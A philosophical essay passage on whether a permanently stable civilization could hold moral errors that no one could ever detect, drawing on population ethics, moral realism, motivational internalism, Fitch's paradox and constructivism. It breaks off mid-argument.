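# Moral error that no one could ever recognize, and whether it counts against a permanently stable civilization

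## What it would mean for a lasting civilization to be wrong without anyone ever knowing

An undetectable moral error is a moral mistake that no one will ever be able to recognize. Whether there could be one is a question for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are about and how anyone might know them. Writers on humanity's long-term future have taken up the question because some of them think a civilization could one day make its values permanent, and any mistaken value would then last as long as the civilization does.

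Suppose a civilization chooses to keep its population at ten billion for a billion years, although its resources would support a hundred times as many people at the same level of welfare. Everyone is content, and the policy wrongs no one on any moral view they hold. Their best thinkers have carefully examined and rejected the claim that more happy lives make the world better.

How well this small civilization does depends on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) gives the standard statement of the total view, on which an outcome is, as far as welfare goes, as good as the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. The average view uses welfare per person instead. If lives last a hundred years, a population of ten billion lasting a billion years comes to 10¹⁷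 lives, and the larger population would have come to 10¹⁹. If every life has the same welfare, w, the total is 10¹⁷w out of a possible 10¹⁹w, so on the total view the civilization achieves 1% of what it could have. The average is w either way (leaving aside the people of earlier ages, who are too few to shift it), so on the average view it achieves all of it.

The philosophers Greaves and Ord make the same point about humanity at large, whose expansion is extremely important on the total view and hardly matters on the average view. They also explain why able people might reject the total view. Derek Parfit showed that it leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that however many people a world contains and however well they live, some larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. But a series of impossibility theorems has shown that every way of avoiding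 this conclusion has some other counterintuitive implication. So the thinkers of the small civilization may have rejected the total view for reasons that good philosophers accept today.

Nobody is likely to point out the error, either. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that past campaigns against discrimination and cruelty succeeded in part because the victims protested, went on strike and argued their own case. Chickens cannot do this, and people slaughter some 200 million of them a day. The problem is worse for people who never come to exist, since there is no one to object.

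### Realism, convergence and lock-in

The small civilization can be wrong only if there is something for it to be wrong about. Sayre-McCord, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), says moral realists agree that moral statements purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. Some accounts add that these facts do not depend on human thought and practice. Without that condition, the policy might be right because all ten billion people endorse it. The form of moral realism that raises a problem for the small civilization is therefore the stronger one, which holds that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes.

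Moral facts can be independent of anyone's attitudes and still depend on minds in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* notes that the moral status of an action usually depends on mental things such as the agent's intentions or the pain that follows, so a definition of realism that excluded every link to minds would immediately make realism false. A realist can agree that welfare is a fact about minds and still hold that no one's opinion settles whether a trillion good lives are better than ten billion.

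Moral realism leaves open whether inquiry would lead anyone to the moral facts. Convergence is agreement on moral questions among all who reason well with full non-moral information, and some philosophers think the truth of realism depends on it. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, calls a disagreement fundamental if it would persist among people who are rational, open to new evidence and fully informed of the relevant non-moral facts. Many have argued, he writes, that if there are fundamental disagreements, then realism is false. A realist who denies this has to say that when two such people disagree, at least one of them is wrong despite making no error in logic or about the non-moral facts. The resulting position, which can be called non-convergent realism, is that there is a moral truth but good reasoning need not lead people to it or make them act on it.

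The ten billion people in the small civilization agree with one another, but that alone is little comfort, because if the total view is true, they agree on something false. Forethought asks instead about "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", in which most people with power reach the correct view of what makes the future good and care enough to pursue it.

Lock-in means fixing a civilization's values or institutions so that they almost certainly last as long as it does. *What is lock-in* gives, among other definitions, a very general one that covers any property of the world that will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel uses the term more specifically, for an artificial general intelligence that is the single highest decision-maker in the world and whose values never change. Neither definition implies that lock-in is bad. The danger is that errors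 in the locked-in values would no longer be corrected over time. In *The Long Reflection*, Ord (2020) observes that persecution and intolerance have clearly declined over centuries, though hardly from one year to the next, and that grave injustices remain, including the treatment of billions of animals in the meat industry. If a civilization had locked in its values a few centuries ago, its persecution and intolerance would not have declined.

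An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that destroys most of the value, or the potential, of humanity's future, though philosophers disagree about the exact wording. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord sorts such events by what they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value. He uses "existential security" for a state in which the risk of such an event is low and stays low. Even a low risk adds up over time. At a steady 1% per century, humanity would last only a hundred centuries on average. If the risk began at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 90%.

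Ord's strategy for humanity has three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, then works out what kind of future would be best during the long reflection, and finally achieves its potential. MacAskill, in an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, suggests that tens of thousands of years of reflection would be like a few minutes compared with the future that follows. He wants humanity to lock in as little as possible beforehand and to avoid committing to any one method of moral inquiry.

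The small civilization is hard to place on this map. It has survived for a billion years, and it did reflect. If the average view is true, it has been in the final phase ever since. If the total view is true, it closed off nearly all of its potential when it fixed its population, which felt like success at the time. "Terrible" is an odd word for a world of contented people, but the literature already includes catastrophes that no one would experience as such. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* includes among its dystopias a world where people deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel, and do not realize what they have lost.

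### Four grades of undetectability

People can fail to recognize a loss because they lack a non-moral fact. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and makes life grim for most people. Powerful AI technology has made its rule permanent, but only the inner core knows this, and everyone else may rationally go on hoping for a recovery that will never come. If they learned about the technology, they would see at once how bad things were. The people of the small civilization, by contrast, already know that their population will never rise and that a hundred times as many could have lived. They could know every non-moral fact and still miss the moral fact that this is a loss.

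A civilization can miss its moral error more or less badly, and treating these cases as the same causes a good deal of confusion. The mildest case is *unnoticed error*. The thinkers of the small civilization stopped at a bad objection to the total view, one that a careful student could have answered, and nobody went back to check. The answer may even be in a library. This mistake remains detectable however many years go by, even if nobody ever detects it.

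In a case of *suppressed error*, the lock-in prevents the inquiry that would reveal the mistake. For example, a constitution might forbid anyone to reopen the question of population. Suppression can also happen without censorship. Forethought raises the possibility of ideas so contagious that people who merely consider them tend to adopt them, and then become less willing to change their minds again. If the barrier were removed, the same people, with the same faculties, would discover that they had been wrong.

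*Error beyond human reflection* is much stranger. It would survive even ideal reflection by humans, meaning reasoning with full non-moral information, no inconsistency and unlimited time. Suppose the small civilization reflected this way, starting from every moral outlook any human has ever held, and rejected the total view every time. Other kinds of minds might still accept it, which is why Forethought asks whether aliens and AIs, as well as humans, would converge. Nick Bostrom once compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, just managing an activity for which their brains are poorly suited. If humans lack some capacity or starting intuition needed to reach the moral truth, unlimited reflection may only make them more confident in the wrong answer.

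The most extreme kind is *error beyond any agent*, which no possible mind could discover, whatever its makeup or starting point. A familiar criticism of realism can lead to this idea. It holds that people's experience and upbringing would have given them the same moral beliefs whatever the moral facts were. If the same were true of every possible mind, no mind's moral beliefs would depend on the facts, and any true ones would be true by luck.

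Almost everyone can accept that moral error may go unnoticed or be suppressed. Some subjectivists think the right outcome for each person is the one an idealized version of that person would prefer. On this view, the ten billion are wrong if they would change their minds after proper reflection but never get the chance. If they have reflected properly and still prefer their small population, there is nothing left for them to be wrong about, though a realist can say they are still wrong. The dispute is therefore about error that survives ideal reflection, and a story about a censored civilization does not show that such error is possible.

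### Truths that no one can find and truths that move no one

A civilization could fail to discover a moral truth, as in the cases so far, or discover it and carry on as before. A moral truth is inaccessible if no inquiry open to the agents in question would establish it, and motivationally inert if it would not move those who came to believe it. The two properties are independent. Suppose the total view is true. The ten billion might never be able to learn this, even though they would soon start enlarging their population if they did. Or they might prove it, teach it to their children and leave the population where it was, in which case their error would be detectable.

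Whether that last story is even coherent depends on how moral belief connects with motivation, which Rosati surveys in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006). According to motivational internalism, anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must feel at least some pull towards doing it. Externalists deny this. They think moral belief motivates only when combined with a suitable desire, which most people have but someone might lack.

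The internalist's best evidence is that people's motivation changes when their moral judgments do. If Jones, who pickets an abortion clinic, loses a long argument with Thomson and comes to believe that abortion is permissible, anyone would expect her to stop picketing. Michael Smith argues that the nature of moral judgment explains this directly, whereas externalists have to assume that good people have a standing desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Smith considers it a fetish to care only about that, and not about justice or the people one loves. Sigrun Svavarsdottir answers that a wish to be moral can exist alongside direct concern for others and can give rise to it. Externalists also cite the amoralist, who seems to make moral judgments but is indifferent to them. Internalists reply that such a person either has not grasped the moral concepts or is speaking insincerely,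 like an unrepentant criminal who tells the judge that what he did was "wrong" hoping for a shorter sentence.

An externalist can accept the story of the indifferent civilization as told. An internalist has to say that people who have no motivation at all to increase the population do not really believe that a larger one would be better. But modern internalists accept that other desires can outweigh moral motivation and that depression or weakness of will can defeat it. So even if internalism is correct, the ten billion might believe the total view, feel slightly motivated to act on it, and still do nothing for a billion years.

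A stronger doctrine, existence internalism, concerns goodness itself rather than people's judgments about it. It holds that nothing is good unless grasping that it is good could motivate someone. On this view, if no one could be moved by learning that the extra lives would be good, then those lives would not be good, and the small civilization has made no mistake.

Inertness can also produce ignorance. Moral inquiry takes effort, and people rarely make the effort when they expect the answer to change nothing. Forethought describes someone who wants to help the poor, believes that this is best, and would not change course on learning that something else was better. She is motivated to do good *de re*, meaning a particular thing she takes to be good, but not *de dicto*, meaning whatever turns out to be best. Ten billion people like her could be kind, fair and devoted to their neighbors without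 anyone ever having a motive to check whether their population was too small. The total view might remain undiscovered for a billion years even if they could discover it with a few years' honest work.

If internalism is true, people could also remain ignorant by avoiding moral beliefs. Such beliefs would necessarily motivate them, so people who like their lives as they are have a reason not to acquire them. Forethought suggests that something like this may explain why people dislike lectures on how much they should give to charity. Avoidance can also be respectable, as when politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is fundamentally mistaken. A civilization could limit its wisest counselors in the same way.

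A civilization that cannot find the moral truth and one that does not care to look for it would be hard to tell apart from the outside, since both would be calm and unanimous. But the first would need better faculties or methods to correct its mistake, while the second would only need to want to correct it. Indifference leaves an error unnoticed, whereas deliberate avoidance that has become part of a civilization's institutions looks more like suppression. Neither indifference nor avoidance is evidence that moral truth can lie beyond the reach of ideal reflection.

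The first question is whether there can be moral error that no one could ever recognize, and if so, of which grade. If there can, the second question is whether such error should count in defining existential security. Someone could accept that the small civilization has lost 99% of what it might have achieved, and still think that a concept meant to guide the protection of humanity's future need not include a loss that nobody could ever have known to prevent. Someone else could reply that humanity is not secure if it has already lost almost everything, whatever the people living then believe.

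## The case that moral truth can lie beyond every inquirer

People facing a hard decision usually assume that there is a right answer and that they might not find it. The best argument for undetectable moral error starts from this assumption. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Thomas Nagel (1979) says that people who deliberate are trying to reach an answer that is correct because of something independent of their reaching it, and that would have been correct even if they had never reached it. Nagel also doesn't assume that the correct answer is whatever a consistent method of deliberation would produce, even with perfect information about the facts. His simplest example is pain. Someone with a burn wants the pain to stop because it is bad, and its badness doesn't depend on his wanting it to stop.

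### The argument from independence

Suppose that some moral claim is true and that nobody's attitudes make it true. The conclusions people reach on reflection are attitudes, so if reflection always led to the truth, something would have to explain why. Non-moral information cannot explain it, because two people can agree on every non-moral fact and still disagree about what is good. Consistency cannot explain it either, because a false view can be consistent. The total view and the average view, for example, are each consistent, but they cannot both be true. Unlimited time helps only people whose methods would eventually lead them to the truth. So nothing in the idea of ideal reflection guarantees that it reaches the moral truth. The total view may still be true, however long the ten billion people of the small civilization reflected before they rejected it.

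This argument removes only one guarantee that inquirers could find moral truth, and there might be another. Perhaps no mind could understand what goodness is without being able to recognize it eventually, much as no one understands addition without being able to add.

The claim that every inquirer might miss some moral truth also does not imply that one moral truth might escape them all. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a computer to list, leaves some true statement about numbers unproved. But no true statement escapes every such system, since another system can include it as an axiom. Similarly, for each kind of mind there might be a moral truth that it never accepts but that another kind of mind finds obvious.

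The independence argument therefore makes a good case that there could be moral errors that human reflection would never reveal. To show that there could be errors no agent could recognize, the argument needs the further premise that a mind built to find the truth obvious would believe it only by luck, and so would not know it.

### How far the realists themselves go

Nagel returned to the subject in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). According to *Going Nowhere* (2009), an essay on that book, he holds that truths about values and reasons do not depend on how they appear to people or on anyone's beliefs or inclinations. Nagel also imagines a world in which the only people have a permanent mental age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, let alone discover it. If a philosopher among them announced that nothing exists except what people like them could conceive, he would be wrong,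 though no one in that world could tell him so. Nagel thinks human adults may be in the same position with other truths.

The thought experiment concerns reality in general, and it extends to ethics if some moral truths require concepts that humans cannot form. The total view does not require such concepts, since anyone who can add can understand it. If the ten billion are wrong, it is because they cannot see that the view is true, and the case of the nine-year-olds does not show that this kind of failure could last through unlimited reflection.

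Nagel is optimistic about ethics itself. He says in the 1979 lectures that if there really are values, it should be possible to understand them better by objective investigation, although he calls present thinking about them very primitive. He also considers the idea that pain plays an essential part in some cosmic order that people cannot immediately grasp, and so is not really bad. He admits that this is logically possible, but calls it farfetched and sees no reason to believe it. A realist can take the same attitude to most proposals about hidden moral truths, since the mere possibility that they are true is no evidence for them.

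Nagel has since come to allow even fewer hidden truths. In *Reflections of a Moral Realist*, a review of Nagel's latest book, Setiya (2023) reports that Nagel now thinks some moral truths were not true until people could make sense of them. Before there was a global system of states, nobody could have formed the idea of rights that individuals hold beyond the borders of their own state. On this view, the ancient Greeks did not overlook a truth when they failed to recognize such rights, although they could and should have seen that slavery was unjust. Setiya wonders why Nagel does not say instead that the truth was there all along and the Greeks were not to blame for missing it, an option Nagel considers in a footnote. Neither view helps the small civilization, because its thinkers have all the concepts they need and used them to reject the total view.

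Russ Shafer-Landau's *Moral Realism* (2003) makes the stronger claim that moral facts are stance-independent. Fitzpatrick's *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (2014) explains that such facts hold whatever the evaluative attitudes of any actual or hypothetical person or group, including people who are ideally rational and informed. Shafer-Landau poses a dilemma for those who think that the attitudes of such ideal people make moral claims true. If someone has to be fair or kind to count as ideal, then some moral standards don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If not, nothing ensures that ideal people would condemn cruelty.

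Shafer-Landau also denies that realists have to predict agreement. Fitzpatrick cites him as an example of a "divergentist" realist, who thinks that disagreement in science is also more common and more persistent than critics of moral realism admit. Shafer-Landau is not a skeptic, since he thinks some moral principles are self-evident, such as that it is wrong, other things being equal, to take pleasure in someone else's pain. Population ethics is unlikely to yield such principles, given its impossibility theorems.

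David Enoch, in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), develops the point about deliberation into an argument for realism. He argues that people cannot sincerely deliberate without supposing that there are truths about what they have reason to do. In his view, this justifies believing in such truths, just as physicists are justified in believing in electrons because they cannot explain their observations without them. Since he thinks these truths do not depend on anyone's responses, he has to explain why people's moral beliefs would match them, and he appeals to evolution. He accepts that realism would be much less plausible if it made moral knowledge a miracle.

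Enoch's argument does not directly support the existence of moral truths that nobody can reach. People deliberate because they hope to find an answer, and an answer no one could ever find is no use to them. Any such truths would be a by-product of moral truth's independence, and deliberation does not require them.

None of these three philosophers argues that some moral truth is in fact beyond every possible mind. Their position is closer to one Fitzpatrick describes, on which moral inquiry is generally reliable but some moral questions, like some scientific ones, may be too hard for humans. He concludes that even fully informed, rational and impartial people need not agree about everything, and he notes that some moral questions may have no determinate answer. If the choice between a large population and a small one is such a question, the ten billion have not made a mistake about which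 is better.

### Obligations that no one can know about

If people can have obligations they cannot know about, at least some moral truths can lie beyond their knowledge. In *Unknowable Obligations*, Roy Sorensen (1995) imagines someone who faces two buttons. One will save Greensboro and the other will destroy it. Doing nothing will also destroy it, and there is no way to know which button is which. Sorensen thinks the person ought to guess correctly and push the button that saves the city.

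Sorensen argues against a principle called Access, which says that an act is obligatory only if its agent can know that it is obligatory. Sider (1995), in *Sorensen on Unknowable Obligations*, defends the principle and explains its appeal. Someone who pushes the wrong button has an excellent excuse, since she could not have known it was wrong. But then it is hard to see what she did wrong, and if she did nothing wrong, she had no obligation to push the other button.

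Sorensen answers that Access would let people escape their obligations by staying ignorant. *Access and Unknowable Obligations* (Bondar 2022) quotes his main example. Someone inherits money and suspects that the will requires her to give some of it to charity. She burns the only copy without reading it. She can then never know that she is obliged to give, so according to Access she may keep everything. Sorensen complains that a principle with this result "dumbs down ethics".

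Sider accepts that after the fire she has no obligation to give the money away. But he holds that before the fire, when she could still have read the will, she was obligated to give the money away and not to burn the will. Sorensen replies that she might also have made herself unable to know about the obligation not to burn it, then about an obligation not to do that, and so on without end. Sider answers that each step needs a new story in which she does something else wrong, and he doubts that anyone could construct the tenth one. Bondar objects that the defense relies on an obligation not to make one's obligations unknowable, which is itself unknowable from a certain perspective.

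If Access were true, a civilization might get rid of a duty to grow by burning its books on population ethics and banning new ones. Sider's reply handles this case well, because burning the books would be wrong. But the reply does not apply to error beyond human reflection, where nobody has destroyed anything and nobody could ever have found the truth. There, a defender of Access must say that the ten billion have no duty to enlarge their population. Sider expects people who find Access attractive to reject any moral theory that makes duty depend on facts the agent cannot know, such as consequences in the distant future.

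Access may be true of duty, but it is a principle about obligation and doesn't determine how good or bad an outcome is. The destruction of Greensboro is a disaster even if nobody had a duty to push the other button. Similarly, the small civilization might do nothing wrong for a billion years and still achieve only 1% of what it could have. An existential catastrophe is a matter of lost value, so a defender of undetectable error can reject unknowable obligations and still accept unknowable losses.

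### Failing without being to blame

In *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege*, Srinivasan (2015) argues that people can fail in their duty without being to blame, even if duty depends on the agent's own mind. Many philosophers had hoped that making duty depend on the mind would rule this out. Her example is Fred, who knows that he ought to donate to whichever of two charities is more effective. He researches both thoroughly, and all his evidence favors Charity B, but Charity A is more effective. Fred gives to B and so fails to do what he ought to have done, but no one should blame him.

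Srinivasan argues that Fred could still go wrong if the rule told him to give to the charity that his evidence favors, because people can also be wrong about their evidence, their beliefs and even their feelings. Her argument draws on Timothy Williamson. Suppose a woman feels just barely cold. If she were very slightly warmer, she would no longer feel cold, but she would probably still believe that she did, because people's beliefs do not track such tiny differences. Her present belief is true, but Williamson thinks it is not knowledge, because it could so easily have been false. So she feels cold without being in a position to know it. According to Srinivasan, the same is true of any condition that a moral rule might mention, so a competent person who knows the rule can still break it without being to blame.

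Her argument is about people who know the moral rule but are ignorant of some other fact. She sets aside people who do not know the rule itself, granting for the sake of argument that such ignorance can also be an excuse. The small civilization does not know the rule, so Fred is at best a partial model for it, but it too could do its best and still fail to do well. In *The Fragile Estate* (2013), her doctoral thesis, Srinivasan suggests that people who find this intolerable could hold instead that what someone ought to do depends on what they believe they ought to do. That would also clear the ten billion of any error, but it would mean giving up realism.

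Williamson's argument may bear more directly on unknowable moral truth. Srinivasan mentions that Suikkanen and Wedgwood have discussed whether it implies that some ethical truths must be unknowable. An example shows why it might. Suppose resources are limited, so that adding people stops making the world better at some exact population. Just below that number, one more person would be an improvement. But anyone who believed this would also believe it just above the number, where it is false, so their belief would not be knowledge. This gives moral truths that no one with human powers of discrimination could know. However, they all lie close to a boundary, where a mistake usually does little harm, and a civilization at one hundredth of its best size is far from that boundary.

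### Fitch's proof

If there are truths no one ever knows, then there are truths no one could know. The logician Frederic Fitch published a proof of this in 1963 and credited it to an anonymous referee, whom scholars later identified as Alonzo Church. Its only assumptions about knowledge are that nobody can know something false and that anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them.

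Let *p* be any truth that no one ever knows. Then the statement "*p*, and no one ever knows *p*" is also true. Call it *q*. Could anyone know *q*?

1. Suppose that someone, at some time, knows *q*.
2. Then she knows the first half of it, so someone knows *p*.
3. She also knows the second half, that no one ever knows *p*. Since nobody can know something false, no one ever knows *p*.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so no one can know *q*.

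The result is awkward for anyone who thinks that every truth is knowable. If they were right, *q* could never be true, so a modest claim about what people could find out would imply that every truth is known by someone at some time. But presumably no one has ever known exactly how many hairs Julius Caesar had when he died.

Let *p* be the claim that the small civilization would be better with a hundred times as many people. Then *q* is the claim that the larger population would be better and that no one ever knows this. If *p* is true and no one ever knows it, then *q* is also true, and no one will ever be in a position to know *q*.

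This is a real example of an unknowable truth with moral content, but it shows very little. The proof would work just as well if the argument for the total view were sitting unread in a library. Someone could learn *p* by reading it, but she would not come to know *q*, because *q* would then be false. Fitch's proof therefore applies even to error that people have merely failed to notice, and gives no reason to believe in error that no one could recognize. Another response is to weaken the claim that Fitch refuted. The philosopher Neil Tennant proposed that every truth is knowable unless the supposition that someone knows it is self-contradictory. This weaker claim doesn't cover *q*, but it still implies that *p* is knowable.

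The word "ever" matters too. If an alien philosopher on a distant planet knew that the small civilization ought to be larger, *q* would be false. The true claim would be that no one in the civilization ever knows this, and the alien could know that claim.

### Losses that no one notices

The small civilization can have lost something even though no one ever misses the extra lives, because a loss can be real without anyone recognizing it afterwards. Suppose that every human being dies painlessly in their sleep one night. Nobody is left to grieve, yet human extinction is the standard example of an existential catastrophe, and no one thinks a survivor has to regret it for it to count as one.

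On the total view, the two losses are nearly the same size. About a hundred billion (10¹¹) people have lived so far. If humanity could have gone on to have 10¹⁹ lives at the same level of welfare but died out tonight, 99.999999% of the possible value would be lost, compared with 99% for the small civilization.

The comparison gets some of its force from the people who die, because they lose the rest of their lives. Nobody in the small civilization loses anything like that. A closer match would be an extinction in which everyone lives a long and happy life but no one has children. The only loss then is that other people never come to exist. On the total view this is still an enormous loss, but on the average view it is no loss if those people's lives would have been no better than average. Someone who sees nothing wrong with this kind of extinction will see nothing wrong with the small civilization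 either. So the extinction case answers only the objection that a loss must have someone to notice it, and does not show that the total view is true.

A critic can reply that people can recognize beforehand that extinction is bad. Anyone who went to bed that night could have said that it would be terrible if nobody woke up, whereas no one in the small civilization ever thinks that its population is too small. But suppose that before the last night everyone had accepted Epicurus's doctrine that death is nothing to the person who dies, and had concluded that painless extinction would not matter. If extinction is a loss only because people judge it to be bad in advance, then this extinction was no loss, and a government could make a deadly plague harmless by first converting everyone to Epicureanism. It is much more natural to say that the Epicureans were wrong.

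The critic can retreat to the weaker claim that a loss must be one somebody *could* recognize. The Epicureans fit this claim, since they could have found the flaw in their doctrine and philosophers who read about them can see it now. No example can refute the claim, because anyone who judges that an example involves a loss has recognized that loss. A story can persuade readers that some losses are undetectable to everyone in the story, but to argue for losses that nobody at all could detect, a realist has to rely on the independence argument and the extra premise about luck.

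## The case that moral truth cannot outrun ideal reflection

The independence argument assumes that some moral claim is true whatever anyone's attitudes are. Many philosophers reject this assumption and think a moral claim is true because people would accept it, or would want what it recommends, after the right kind of reflection. A realist might also expect people who reflect ideally to get the answers right, but would say they accept the answers because the answers are true. If moral truth instead depends on the results of reflection, people don't need luck to reach it, because their conclusions don't have to match facts that were already there. This also seems to leave no room for an error that survives ideal reflection.

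### What fully rational people would want

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith gives a demanding account of this kind, starting with reasons for action. Someone who mistakes a glass of petrol for gin may want to drink it, but she has a good reason not to. Smith explains this by imagining a fully rational version of her, with no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and desires that form a coherent and justifiable whole. This ideal adviser would want her not to drink the petrol, and for Smith, her having a reason not to drink it consists in that fact.

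Smith adds that reasons are the same for everyone in the same circumstances. There is a reason to do something only if all fully rational people would want it done in those circumstances, whatever desires they started with. An act is morally right, roughly, when they would all want it done. Smith accepts that if fully rational people would not agree, there are no moral truths. He is optimistic that they would agree, partly because of how moral views have changed over history.

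If all fully rational people would want the small civilization to grow, the ten billion are mistaken, and they would discover this if they became fully rational. If all fully rational people would want the population to stay as it is, the policy is right. If fully rational humans would prefer the small population but fully rational aliens would prefer the large one, there is no truth about which to choose. Fully rational humans would not miss a moral truth in any of these cases, because they are among the people whose agreement makes a moral claim true.

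Smith's account therefore rules out moral errors that human reflection could never uncover, as well as those that no agent could uncover. The ten billion could still be wrong because nobody noticed a flaw in their reasoning, or because their constitution forbade anyone to look for one.

### What follows from a person's own values

Sharon Street does not expect everyone to agree. As Walden explains, she thinks that people's reasons depend on the particular values they happen to have, and denies that merely valuing things commits them to any substantive morality. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), Street argues that constructivism is a distinct position about the nature of value as well as a method for working out principles of justice. Her best-known argument against realism is evolutionary.

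*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a philosophy seminar, sets out the position. Something is a reason for a person to act because the judgment that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of all her other judgments about reasons. Suppose a woman judges that she must get to Rome immediately, and the only way is to fly. Then it follows from her own judgment that she has a reason to get on a plane, even if she has never heard of planes.

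A person's own judgments can also conflict. Beth thinks she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street resolves the conflict in favor of whichever judgment is more deeply Beth's own, which depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to the rest of her values. So Beth should leave the chili alone, although she sees nothing wrong with it.

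The small civilization could be in Beth's position. Suppose its people are glad that their ancestors let humanity grow from one billion to ten, and glad simply because so many more people had good lives. If they hold this view more deeply than their objections to the total view, then keeping the population at ten billion is a mistake by their own standards, though they might never connect the two thoughts. But if their opposition to growth fits everything they value more deeply, Street's view provides no further standard by which they could be wrong.

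The handout objects that Street assumes more than she admits. Suppose Beth judges that her friend Carl must get to Rome. From Beth's point of view, Carl has a reason to board a plane, but no one would conclude that he really has one. Why should a person's judgments about herself determine what reasons she really has? Street replies that a person is, in an important sense, her deepest values. That is itself a view about what matters, and a realist can reject it. The ten billion's deepest values may determine what they would regard as a mistake without determining whether they have made one.

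### What survives every improvement in information

Wright (1995) observes in *Truth in Ethics* that anti-realists about ethics have typically denied that moral statements are true. He instead keeps moral truth but ties it to inquiry. He calls a statement superassertible if some available state of information supports it and every achievable enlargement of that information would still support it, as Edwards (1996) summarizes in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*. If moral truth is superassertibility, the total view can be true only if someone could find a case for it that no further evidence or argument would ever overturn.

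This account would also let the ten billion be wrong if they stopped inquiring too soon. Whether they could be wrong after ideal reflection depends on whose inquiry counts. If "available" means available to humans, a case for the total view that humans could never appreciate would not make the view true. If it means available to any possible mind, a lasting case that only aliens could appreciate would make the view true. The wider reading rules out errors that no possible mind could recognize, but still allows errors that humans could not recognize even after ideal reflection.

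Fitch's proof is a problem for both readings, because nobody could have lasting grounds for believing both that a larger population would be better and that no one ever knows this. The account therefore needs an exception like Tennant's for claims about what people never know, but the exception doesn't allow for truths about population that no one could recognize.

Edwards makes a different objection, that Wright's definition overlooks the many tests that might not give the right answer even under ideal conditions. Moral reflection looks like such a test, if it is a test at all. Timothy Williamson doubts that superassertibility can play the role of truth in any but the most limited subjects, and Wright responds in *Realism, Pure and Simple?* (1994). In *Irresolvable Disagreement, Objectivist Antirealism and Logical Revision*, Harth (2020) defends the account for ethics in particular. He thinks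 it can preserve moral objectivity without the realist's difficulty in explaining how anyone has access to moral facts.

Suppose two people reflect perfectly on population ethics and still disagree. In *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, Wright (2021) considers the common thought that comedy and basic taste are not objective because people can disagree about them without either being at fault. If population ethics were like comedy and taste in this respect, neither person would have missed anything.

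Davis, in *An Alternative to Relativism*, argues that an anti-realist can resist this conclusion. In his view, moral truth depends partly on rules about what people may properly assert. These rules refer to human responses or practices, and people who know every relevant fact and reason flawlessly may still disagree about what the rules imply. But moral truth is not relative to each person, so at least one of them is mistaken, in a special sense that involves no ignorance or faulty reasoning. Davis calls this position divergentism, a word Fitzpatrick applied to realists such as Shafer-Landau.

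If Davis is right, the ten billion could reflect ideally and still be wrong, even though moral truth depends on human attitudes. Giving up realism would therefore not be enough to rule out error that remains after ideal reflection. An anti-realist would also have to say that ideal people would agree, that the truth is different for different people, or that there is no truth where ideal people disagree. Wright once defended a view like Davis's but later abandoned it, partly because it is hard to explain what the mistake consists in.

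### What a truth that no one could accept would mean

Lukas Gloor, who has written extensively on moral anti-realism, has a similar worry about realism and asks what it could mean for a moral claim to be true if everyone could be wrong about it even under ideal reasoning conditions. He would call himself a realist if, under such conditions, philosophically inclined people all found the question of what is good clear enough to answer and largely agreed on the answer. He doesn't expect this, because he thinks the hard questions, including those of population ethics, will always be hard and competent people will often disagree about them.

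A realist can reply that many truths have gone undiscovered, such as the number of hairs on Caesar's head. Someone could have discovered that number by counting. It is harder to say how the ten billion could discover a moral error, since they are supposed to have all the non-moral facts and to have considered every argument already.

I think the realist's best answer is that people already know what "better" means from easier cases, such as relieving a burn, and that it means the same thing applied to populations. So they can understand the claim that a larger population would be better without knowing how to establish it. Gloor's question still has some force, because the realist has to explain how the word comes to apply to a case where no ideal person would apply it.

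Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) takes an intermediate position. Parfit was a realist who thought that agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it, whatever they want. He hoped that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences. On his view, agreement would not make these beliefs true, but deep disagreement under these conditions would make it hard to defend the claim that people can recognize moral truths.

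Parfit could therefore make sense of the claim that the ten billion reflected ideally and were still wrong. He only hoped that nothing like this was true. If something like it is true, the total view might still be correct, but he would have much less reason to trust anyone's intuitions about it, including his own.

His conditions could also make agreement too easy to claim. In *What Matters about Meta-Ethics?*, Schroeder complains that Parfit accused other philosophers of misunderstanding or not believing their own views. Parfit said this of Schroeder, who had merely acknowledged that some apparent counterexamples to his theory were intuitively forceful and tried to explain them away. If a realist could likewise say that the ten billion do not really reject the total view, then no disagreement would ever count against the hope that ideal people would agree.

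### How moral words get their meaning

A theory of meaning might limit moral error without making moral truth depend on reflection. In *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, Dogramaci (2021) defends a modest realism on which torturing a pig for pleasure is wrong no matter what anyone thinks. He wants to answer the worry that communities give incompatible answers to the same moral questions. If *n* communities all disagree and we have no reason to think one is more reliable than the others, each has at best a 1 in *n* chance of being right.

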